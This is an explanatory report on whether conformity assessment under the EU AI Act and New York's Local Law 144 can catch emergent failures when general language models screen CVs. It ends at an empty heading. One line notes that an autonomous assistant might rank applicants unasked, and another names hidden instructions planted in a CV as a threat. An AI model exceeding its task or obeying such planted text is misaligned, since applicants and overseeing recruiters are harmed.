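# Can conformity assessment catch emergent failures when general language models make high-stakes decisions?

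## What a conformity check assumes, and how a language model differs from a purpose-built classifier

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product or system meets specified legal requirements before it goes on the market or into use. It was developed for manufactured goods such as machinery, toys and medical devices, and lawmakers now apply it to software that ranks job applicants, grades students or judges borrowers. For a long time that software was usually a purpose-built classifier, such as a credit scorecard, trained to make one decision from a fixed set of inputs. Today it may be a general model, meaning a language model that isn't trained for any single task and that users steer with written instructions. Repurposing means using a general model for a specific decision it was neither built nor assessed for.

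A system built on a repurposed model can fail in ways that no test of its parts would show. The model may be sound, the prompt sensible and the surrounding software working, yet together they can still reject the wrong people. A check before release can catch such failures only if the assumptions behind it hold. Those assumptions mostly hold in product safety, so this section starts there.

### The check in product safety

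ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for the field, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. The object may be a product, process, service, system or person.

A kettle, for example, may be required to keep its handle below a certain temperature while the water boils. A laboratory takes a few kettles from the production line, boils water in them under a written procedure and measures the handle temperatures. After the tests are reviewed for adequacy and the evidence is judged sufficient, the manufacturer signs a statement of conformity. ISO/IEC call such a statement a declaration when it comes from the manufacturer and certification when it comes from an independent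 body. The statement covers a stated scope and is not by itself a legal guarantee. Keeping it valid requires repeated checks, called surveillance.

This check works because the kettles and the conditions they are used in vary little. The thousandth kettle has the same handle as the five tested in the laboratory, and water boils at about the same temperature in every kitchen (slightly lower in the mountains, which reduces the risk). The requirement is also numerical, so two laboratories are unlikely to disagree about what counts as a pass, even if their measurements differ.

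That last point holds less well for AI, even for systems that are not language models. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but sets no figure. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the European standards now in preparation to settle the procedure, but not which errors are worse or how many are tolerable. Those decisions would fall to the provider, the company that markets the system under its own name. Their example is a melanoma detector. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would score a high accuracy while missing every case. Similarly, if recruiters advance 5 applicants in 100, a hiring tool that rejects everyone agrees with them 95% of the time. For hiring and education systems, the provider also carries out the check itself, without an outside body,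 under a procedure called internal control, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*.

### Why testing suits a purpose-built classifier

A bank's scorecard might use twelve inputs, such as income, existing debts and years at the current address. The model receives only those twelve fields for every applicant. The developer trains it on some of the historical cases and tests the finished model on the rest. These held-out cases stand in for future applicants, which is fair if they resemble the people on whom the bank will use the model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the resemblance has to extend to subgroups and their combinations, which takes a lot of data.

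It is also good practice to fix the rules before looking at the results. For example, *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on the reliable deployment of AI agents, chooses cut-off scores on development cases and freezes them before using 375 held-out clinical cases to compute an exact 95% lower bound on the success rate. The bound applies only to the cases that the system handled by itself. The total also includes cases passed on for review, whose success is assumed.

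If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean tests put it below about 1%. To derive this, let p be the true failure rate. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5%, the risk of error that the tester accepts, gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged this rule on surgeons who were reporting series of operations without complications, and recommended it for n above 30.

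*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) turns test results into operational risk by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate, which gives the expected number of failures. A tool that passed all 300 of its tests could still have a failure rate of one per cent, which would mean 500 failures a year for an employer with 50,000 applications.

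The bound is also easy to overinterpret. If 40 of the 300 test cases come from applicants over 55, the bound for that group is 3/40, or 7.5%. The 95% confidence level also applies only to a single run of tests. A developer who hits a failure, patches something and starts again gets another chance to pass by luck. If the true failure rate is 1%, the probability that all 300 tests in a run are clean is about 5%. Over ten such runs, if the patches fix nothing, the probability that at least one run is clean is about 40%.

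Above all, the bound covers only the conditions the tester sampled. Tests on loan applications from 2024 bound the failure rate only for similar applications. A recession changes who applies, and then the scorecard can go wrong too. But because the scorecard uses only twelve fields, the bank can at least compare new applicants with old ones field by field and notice the change.

### The same job done by a language model

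In an invented example, a wholesaler hires warehouse supervisors and receives 2,000 CVs a month. Its personnel department rents access to a language model and writes a prompt that asks it to rate each CV from 1 to 10. A small program extracts the rating from the reply and forwards every CV rated 7 or higher to a recruiter. Before switching the tool on, the department tests it on 300 old CVs from clearly qualified applicants, and the tool forwards all 300.

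By the rule above, the tool wrongly rejects fewer than about 1% of such applicants. "The tool" here means the configured system the department tested, which includes the model, its prompt, output format, context, settings and surrounding software.

| What the output depends on | As tested | A later change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version on offer in March | The supplier retires it and offers a successor |
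| Prompt | "Rate this CV from 1 to 10 for the job below" | A manager adds "we need people who fit in quickly" |
| Context | The job description | The job description and two pages about the company |
| Output format | A short assessment, then the rating | The rating alone, to save money |
| Settings | Randomness at the minimum | The default value in a new software package |
| Surrounding software | One CV per request | Twenty CVs per request, in ranked order |
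| Input | CVs that applicants wrote themselves | CVs that applicants wrote with a chatbot |

An office can make most of these changes in an afternoon without telling anyone. Several of them can't be made to a scorecard, because it has no field for the company's culture and no written instructions for a manager to reword.

Strictly, the 300 clean tests describe only the configuration in the middle column. The department could test some of the alternatives too, but not all of them, because prompts and contexts are free text and can vary without limit. Three versions of each of the first six items make 729 configurations, and 300 tests of each would take 218,700 requests. The department could afford that and could reuse the same 300 CVs, but whoever lists the configurations would still have to guess what the office will want next year.

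A good score for the model alone also doesn't show that a system built on it is fit for its use. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives the example of a credit-decision pipeline and an internal search assistant that run on the same model but need quite different limits on failure. Conformity assessment therefore relies heavily on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A general model, however, has no single purpose to test against.

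The evidence on how much these changes matter in practice is mixed. The nearest comparison is with language models that grade other texts, since a CV screener also grades a text against criteria. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge the work of other models, minor changes of wording, such as deleting an instruction about the default score, could shift a judge's agreement figures by 1 to 5 percentage points. Changing the randomness setting shifted one judge's figures by at most 0.6 points. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews earlier work that found effects from extra whitespace, polite phrases and the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Prompt sensitivity is the general term for changes in output caused by differences in wording, format or order that should not matter.

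The setup used to run a model can also affect its test scores. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a re-run of eleven models on questions about Indian financial regulation, with a uniform limit on answer length, different logging and, for some models, a different route to the model. Ten of the scores moved by up to 4.2 points, some up and some down, and one moved by 10.6. The re-run left out a twelfth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because new access keys no longer reached it. If a certified model became unavailable, nobody could repeat the tests behind its certificate.

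*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) reports that, across 58 prompts and six models used to score research papers, the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. The models also returned different kinds of score for the same prompts. DeepSeek R1 returned 7,427 fractional scores in 161,240 answers, while Llama 4 Scout returned four. A program that accepts only whole numbers would therefore fail on thousands of DeepSeek's answers but very few of Llama's.

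Some of the alarm about prompt sensitivity is overdone. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) covers seven models, twelve prompt templates and six benchmarks, and traces much of the reported sensitivity to crude scoring programs that failed to recognise correct answers in an unfamiliar format. When a language model did the scoring instead, the correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts rose from 0.31 to 0.92. This suggests that the models are less sensitive than reported, but a screening system can still fail in this way, because the wholesaler's program is part of the system and reads replies just as crudely. If it looks for the rating at the end of the reply and the rating comes first, it rejects the applicant, however sensible the reply was.

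In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a language model scored forecasters' written reasoning. Changing the order of the criteria or the format of the answer left between 89.5% and 94.5% of the scores identical. The paper concludes that the scores are stable, which seems fair for averages over many texts. But a 5% to 10% chance that such a change would alter a score may matter to an applicant near the cut-off.

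General models can be extremely dependable under narrow conditions. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some pairings of a model with a question template produced no failures in 100,000 runs when each result was a majority vote over eight answers. If those runs count as independent, the rule of 3/n puts the failure rate below 0.003%. Where failures occurred, they clustered on a few inputs, and the clustering grew as more answers went into the vote. A general model with a fixed template can therefore be tested much like a classifier, but the evidence applies only to that template and no longer holds once somebody edits it.

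### Emergent failures and ordinary errors

An emergent failure arises from some combination of model, prompt, context, users and scale, and testing each part alone does not reveal it. Four kinds are worth distinguishing.

Some emergent failures depend on context. The wholesaler's tool treats men and women alike when the prompt contains only the job description, but not when it also includes two pages about the company. Researchers have found this pattern in hiring experiments. It is one source of the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it behaves in use, which is known as the evaluation gap.

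Other failures depend on how the question is asked. The tool rates CVs sensibly one at a time, but when the software gives the same model two of those CVs and asks for the better one, the model tends to pick whichever came first.

Some failures can develop over time even if nobody at the wholesaler changes the system. The supplier may replace the model but keep its name, applicants may learn which phrases earn a 7, or the job may shift from forklifts to scheduling software. Catching these failures requires post-market monitoring, which means systematically collecting and reviewing data on how the system performs after release.

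The last kind depends on many users sharing a model. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model in the same way and it makes the same errors each time, each employer's error rate is still 10%, but one qualified applicant in ten is rejected by all of them.

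Many failures, including some serious ones, are not emergent. A model might misread dates, fail to recognise a Polish vocational certificate, invent a degree, or mark down foreign names under every prompt and in every context. A program might drop the second page of each CV. A decent held-out sample will expose all of these errors. Rare failures are not necessarily emergent either. A fault that affects one CV in 10,000 will probably not show up in 300 tests. Running more tests of the same sort can reveal that fault, but not an emergent failure, because none of those tests includes the conditions that produce it.

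*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for putting an upper limit on the probability that a system's next output will contain a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. The limit remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. It would be useful to a conformity assessor, but calculating it takes a lot of labelled data. On recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories, the method needed an average of about 3,000 sessions, each correctly labelled, to bring the limit below 10%. A variant that also used automatic labels reduced the number of verified labels to about 900 but increased the number of sessions to nearly 9,000.

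The guarantee requires the test cases to be independent draws from the conditions of actual use, or from conditions that differ from them in a known and limited way. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the probability of failure can change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, since past draws then carry no information about future ones.

Under that condition, a test before release can catch two of the four kinds of failure, those of context and of question form, provided the tester runs the whole configured system on a sample of real cases, with the real company text and question format. No sample drawn now can contain a failure introduced by next year's model, because that model is not part of this year's conditions. A single employer's data also won't show that a rejection is the applicant's tenth, however large the sample.

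### Two measurements of fairness

Much of the law on automated hiring concerns discrimination, and testers measure it in two main ways.

A paired test submits two cases that are identical except for one attribute and compares the decisions. The wholesaler's department might take 300 CVs, run each once under the name Thomas and once under the name Fatima, and count the pairs in which the outcome differs. If no pair differs, the rule of 3/n again implies that the name changes the decision for fewer than about 1% of such CVs in that configuration. Paired tests suit language models because the tester only needs to know that the two decisions should match, not which decision is right.

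The impact ratio compares groups by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the ratio is 0.8. In the United States, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This employer just meets the threshold, but if 39 women advanced instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78 and fall below it.

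An employer should not conclude much from that one woman. In groups of 100, a tool equally likely to advance men and women would still produce a gap of ten points or more, in either direction, about 15% of the time. In groups of 1,000, the same gap would almost never arise by chance, yet the ratio is 0.8 in both cases.

The rule's official standing is also in doubt. It comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027, with no change to how other agencies apply the guidelines. *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, published by Law360, reports that the proposal then went to the White House for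 review. Employers and auditors will still be able to calculate impact ratios without the guidelines.

The two measurements can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose the tool marks down every CV with a two-year gap in employment, and more women than men have such gaps. Changing the name on a CV doesn't change the result, so the paired test finds no difference, but the impact ratio drops. Or suppose the name does matter, but it helps the man in 5 pairs out of 100 and the woman in another 5. The selection rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1.0, even though the decision depended on the name in 10 of the 100 pairs.

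Neither measurement can show whether a penalty for career gaps is justified. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under civil rights law the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A tool that advanced the longest CVs might pass both measurements, but the wholesaler would still not know which applicants can run a warehouse.

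## A general chatbot turned into a CV screener under the EU AI Act

The wholesaler only rented a language model and wrote a prompt, but that is enough to make it the provider of a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act. The Act applies its strictest rules to particular uses, whatever the technology. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among those uses. The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, so no employer has to carry out a conformity assessment yet.

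*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a case close to the wholesaler's. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series, though the views are the author's own. In the case, a developer sells a chat system that runs on a large language model, but does not offer it for any high-risk use. Another company licenses it and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a fixed template, sends the filled template to the model, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate.

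### How the company becomes the provider

Article 25(1)(c) transfers responsibility from the developer to the company. The amended wording, published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, applies when someone takes an AI system that is already on the market and not classified as high-risk, and changes its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

All of this is true of the recruiting tool. The chat system was on sale for general use, and the company gave it a new purpose, ranking applicants. Article 6 refers to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, where point 4(a) covers recruitment, including filtering applications. The company therefore takes on the provider's duties under Article 16. CERRE stresses that the new purpose triggers these duties, even without a technical change to the model.

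It also makes no difference whether the company sells the tool or keeps it for its own personnel department, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The wholesaler would be both the provider and the deployer, which the Act defines as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A company that rents a bare model instead of a finished chat system reaches the same position more directly, because it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name.

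The developer of the chat system stops being the provider of that specific system but has to help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25(2) has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This could matter a lot for emergent failures, because the developer may already know about some of them. For example, if the developer tells the wholesaler that its model favours whichever candidate comes first in a batch, the wholesaler could shuffle the batches.

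A large exception removes the duty to help if the developer has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service might be enough. CERRE points out that nobody has settled what form the restriction must take, or whether the developer must back it with technical safeguards. A company that ignores the restriction still becomes the provider, but the developer doesn't have to help it.

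Article 25(4) may fill part of the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, now expressly including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. It has no opt-out like the one in paragraph 2, but CERRE considers it unclear whether a developer who has used that opt-out must still help under paragraph 4. Even if so, a wholesaler with 2,000 CVs a month will have little power to negotiate with a frontier laboratory. The laboratory may not know about the tool, because the Act doesn't appear to oblige the wholesaler to tell it about the change of purpose.

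### What Articles 9 to 15 require

Once it is a provider, the company has to meet seven sets of requirements.

| Article | Subject | What it means for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to applicants, reduce them, and test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance |
| 10 | Data | Check that the data suit the region, the jobs and the applicants, and look for bias |
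| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the system, the rented model and the tests before release, and keep the description current |
| 12 | Records | Log events automatically, so that somebody can trace a doubtful ranking |
| 13 | Instructions | Tell recruiters what the tool is for, how accurate it is and when it tends to fail |
| 14 | Human oversight | Enable a recruiter to understand, ignore and overrule a ranking |
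| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate accuracy, cope with errors and inconsistencies, and resist tricks such as hidden instructions in a CV |

Article 9 comes closest to addressing emergent failures. It requires the provider to consider the risks of both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse for as long as the system is in service. A manager adding "we need people who fit in quickly" to the prompt is highly foreseeable misuse, as are larger batches of CVs and a pasted company brochure. A provider that takes Article 9 seriously would list such changes and either test them or lock the prompt.

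Article 10 fits a rented model less well, because lawmakers wrote most of it for companies that train models. The recruiting company trains nothing and cannot inspect the training data. For systems developed without training, the article applies only to the test data. The wording is unclear on whether this covers a tool built on a model someone else trained, but in practice the company has only the test data.

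Testing for bias can also require facts about applicants that data protection law usually bars employers from processing, such as ethnic origin or health. Sex and age don't have this special protection. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The wholesaler could therefore lawfully use such data as a provider or a deployer, if the test strictly requires them.

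### Internal control, step by step

Article 43 requires providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, to use an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that support the Act). Providers of hiring, education and credit systems always assess their own systems, a procedure called internal control, even where no harmonised standard exists.

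Annex VI describes the procedure in a few lines. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which covers areas such as responsibilities, design control and record keeping. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements in the table above. Lastly, it verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after release match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

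Internal control involves only a review of documents. The testing happens earlier, under Article 9, and the reviewer reads the dated, signed test reports that Annex IV requires in the technical documentation. So whether the procedure exposes a failure depends mainly on whoever chose the test cases, perhaps months earlier.

To find an emergent failure in the wholesaler's tool, an assessor would need the exact model version and settings, the template, every text the office may insert into it, the size and order of the batches, and the program that reads the replies. The assessor would also need test results for all of this running together and a list of the changes the instructions permit. Annex IV covers most of these items in general terms. For example, it requires an account of how the provider used or integrated pre-trained tools from third parties, but it does not mention prompts. A lenient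 reviewer might accept a file with forty pages on the model and one sentence on the prompt, and under internal control the reviewer may be a colleague of the person who wrote the file.

No outsider has to read the file before the tool starts ranking applicants, but market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can demand it later.

### What the Act leaves to the provider

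The Act fixes neither the measure of accuracy, nor the threshold, nor the range of conditions to test.

The choice of measure can decide which tool looks better. Suppose 200 of the wholesaler's 2,000 monthly applicants are worth interviewing. A strict version of the tool forwards 150 of them and 50 unsuitable applicants. It handles 1,900 of the 2,000 CVs correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. A more lenient version forwards 190 suitable applicants and 190 unsuitable ones. Its accuracy is only 90%, but it rejects 10 suitable applicants instead of 50. A provider who reports accuracy would choose the strict version, and one who reports the share of suitable applicants found would choose the lenient one. Either provider could call its figure appropriate under Article 15.

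The Act leaves thresholds just as open. Article 9 requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is good statistical practice, but it gives no numbers. A careful provider might decide that the tool may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, with 95% confidence. By the rule of 3/n, this takes 150 qualified CVs with no wrong rejections, or 900 if the provider tests six groups of applicants separately. A less careful provider might accept 5% overall, stop after 60 qualified CVs with no wrong rejections, and could still sign the same declaration as the careful one.

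The range of test conditions matters most for emergent failures. The careful provider might test all 900 CVs with only the bare job description and in a single order. If the office is likely to use five company texts, testing each with the CVs in two orders would take ten configurations and produce 9,000 results. The extra runs need little computing. Most of the effort goes into finding 900 CVs that experienced recruiters agree are good, and the provider can reuse those. Still, apart from the general duty to address foreseeable risks, no provision requires the provider to test ten configurations rather than one. An authority that objected would have to show that the missing condition was foreseeable, which should get easier as researchers publish more failures of this kind.

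### Recruiters with a general assistant

In a variant of CERRE's example, the company licenses the chat system as an assistant for all employees, including the personnel department, without building anything itself. Recruiters still screen and rank by hand, but they may ask the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider.

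The company can argue that it never gave the assistant a new purpose and that a summary only prepares a human decision. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk of harm, but not if they profile people. EU law defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as performance at work, and a table that compares three candidates comes close to that.

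Applicants can suffer much the same harm as under a tool built for CV screening. Suppose a recruiter asks for a table comparing three candidates, and the assistant leaves out one candidate's forklift licence because the other two CVs don't mention one. The recruiter then makes the decision without the assistant's help, but relies on an incomplete table.

Even if the law required an assessment here, it would be harder to carry out, because the eight recruiters type their own requests and there is no common template to test. An assessor would need several weeks of logged requests with the CVs attached, which few companies keep, and would have to compare the summaries with the original CVs.

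CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems, which would fit poorly with a law meant to be proportionate. The concern is fair, but a high threshold favours companies that improvise, because a company that builds a fixed, testable tool must go through the whole procedure, while one whose recruiters make up prompts as they go may face no assessment.

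Assistants that plan and act on their own make the problem worse. An assistant told to fill a vacancy by Friday might rank the applicants without being asked to. Article 25(1)(c) presupposes that somebody modified the system's purpose, and CERRE considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's behaviour.

### Is the assistant itself high-risk?

One answer to these cases is to hold the assistant's developer responsible, as paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggests. Under that paragraph, if the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help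 a developer whose advertising shows recruiters using the assistant.

On this reading, an assistant marketed for "every team, from sales to HR" is a high-risk system from the start. Its developer is the provider and is responsible for the conformity assessment, while the company whose recruiters use it is only a deployer. That would close the gap in responsibility but would not necessarily expose many failures, because the developer would have to test the assistant for hiring in general, without the wholesaler's company texts or CVs and without knowing its recruiters' habits.

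A lawyer for the developer could answer from the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies, including "the specific context and conditions of use". A brochure that names no context arguably specifies no such use. Article 25(1)(c) also expressly covers general-purpose systems that nobody has classified as high-risk. If broad marketing alone made a system high-risk, that provision would apply only to systems whose developers had carefully excluded high-risk uses. The draft's treatment of foreseeability is also awkward, because paragraph 10 places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, while paragraph 12 treats a use's foreseeability as a reason to count it as intended.

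The Commission's reading also has support in Recital 85 of the Act, which accepts that general-purpose systems may be high-risk by themselves. And it would be odd if a developer could sell to personnel departments and disclaim responsibility for the result in the small print. The reading is persuasive when the marketing shows the system being used for hiring, but harder to reconcile with the definition when the marketing only promises help with everything.

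Developers can avoid the dispute and keep their assistants out of the high-risk class by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, and many probably will. But much the same wording would trigger the opt-out in Article 25(2), which could release them from helping the companies that build on their assistants.

The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Even a final version would not be legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation.

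### The new dates and the missing standards

Standards should eventually narrow some of the choices the Act leaves open. Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees must then prove its case, as the Commission explains in its answers on standardisation.

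The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. To speed things up, the bodies decided that they could skip the final vote on a standard after a positive public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). ETUC, the European trade union confederation, also reports strict time limits on resolving comments in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The faster process is a concern because these standards have to define what counts as a sufficient test for bias. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy, and on 27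 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The delay is one reason lawmakers amended the Act. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postpones the duties for Annex III uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed tying the start dates to the availability of standards and guidance, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so the duties for hiring will apply in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready.

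One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026 after its citation in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). For the recruiting company, it changes only the first of the three checks in Annex VI. It covers governance, documentation and control over the life cycle, mainly for the purposes of Article 17. A company could follow it fully and still release a screener that favours whichever CV comes first.

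The rest were still in development in October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists risk management (prEN 18228), bias (prEN 18283) and the conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285) as drafts. Accuracy is less well covered. An earlier Portail Qualité sheet listed prEN 18229-2 as covering "accuracy and robustness", but by July 2026 that number belonged to a draft on transparency. The major European projects on the July sheet include evaluation methods for computer vision but no equivalent for text. The closest match for a CV screener is ISO/IEC 23282, an unfinished international project on natural language processing.

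### Can self-assessment work?

The procedure has strengths despite these gaps. It applies to the system and its purpose, so the wholesaler has to show that its tool, including the prompt, works as a CV screener, and cannot rely on the model's benchmark scores alone. The requirements are also technology-neutral. The same articles apply to a credit scorecard and a chatbot, so lawmakers could regulate prompts without having to foresee them. The duty to address foreseeable risks also grows with what providers can be expected to know, whereas a fixed list of tests written in 2024 would already look dated.

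Mökander, Axente, Casolari and Floridi made a broader version of this case in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2022). They read the Commission's original proposal as the outline of a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, in which checks before release and monitoring afterwards support each other. In the same year, an overlapping group turned the idea into a working procedure, capAI, with an internal review protocol that covers a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. A wholesaler that followed such a protocol honestly, using its real templates and company texts, would have a good chance of catching failures of context and question form.

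The assessment depends on the company's honesty, because the company that wants to release the tool also picks the metric, the threshold and the test cases, and judges the result. Defenders can point out that manufacturers of many ordinary products do the same, though a kettle maker signs against a temperature limit that it did not choose. They can also argue that nobody knows a product better than its maker, and that a false declaration is risky when fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Mökander and his co-authors themselves called for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts, and for stronger safeguards around internal checks.

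The lack of criteria seems the more serious of those two problems. A notified body reading the wholesaler's file today would also have no official threshold to judge it against. It might usefully ask harder questions about the prompt, but it could not cite a published rule under which 60 test CVs were too few.

Critics also object that the provider sees little of the model it depends on. This is only a limited obstacle to finding failures, because a paired test only requires the provider to submit two CVs and read the two replies. Access to the developer's knowledge would help the provider explain a failure, fix it, or guess where to look for the next one. It would also help the provider check whether the test CVs were in the training data, since good results would mean little if they were. The provider could get some of this information under Article 25(2), unless the developer has opted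 out.

CERRE raises the separate problem that general-purpose systems have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline, so it is hard to say when a change takes them beyond what was checked. This is much less of a problem for the recruiting tool once its first assessment provides that baseline. A later change that the assessment did not foresee, and that affects compliance or the intended purpose, counts as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. The problem remains for the general assistant that every employee uses, because it never gets a baseline.

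"The whole system" does not always include everything that affects the decision. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own valid assessment. One rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. When the vendor of the risk rating recalibrates it and makes it more accurate for elderly patients, the ward alarms may get worse, although nobody has changed them. Similarly, an employer might use one product to place job advertisements, a second to rank CVs and a third to score interviews, and hold a declaration of conformity for each, without anyone having tested the three together.

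## New York City's required bias audits of hiring tools

The EU's duties for hiring tools won't apply until December 2027, but New York City has enforced a narrower requirement, Local Law 144, since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the law made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers have published these audits for more than three years, which makes the law a useful precedent for a compulsory check.

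### What an audit contains

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool was audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool.

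The auditor must be independent, which is stricter than the EU's internal control, but the auditor's task is small. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports the share of each sex and racial group that advances, and for a tool that scores people, the share of each group that scores above the sample median. The auditor also reports the impact ratios, does the same for combinations such as Hispanic women, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

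Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might have to answer to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces anti-discrimination law. So the audit is not strictly a conformity assessment, because the employer only has to show that somebody did the calculation, and the results don't have to meet any requirement.

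The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job, or how it treats older, disabled or pregnant applicants. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) attributes the short list of protected groups partly to industry lobbying, which also influenced how the law defines the tools it covers.

### Employers decide whether their tool is covered

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or based on other factors.

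Suppose the wholesaler opens a branch in New York. Its program forwards CVs rated 7 or higher and nobody reads the others, so the law covers the program. If the program instead showed recruiters every CV with its rating, the wholesaler could argue that the rating was only one factor among several and skip the audit. The recruiters might still read only the CVs with high ratings. This argument would be weaker under the EU AI Act, which classifies a CV-ranking tool mainly by its purpose.

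Outsiders can't check this judgement. Wright and 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, decided that it didn't cover their tools, or used no such tools. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit report doesn't show whether an employer complied. The rule also creates a bad incentive, because an employer whose trial audit looks embarrassing can avoid publishing anything by giving recruiters slightly more say.

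### What the published audits show

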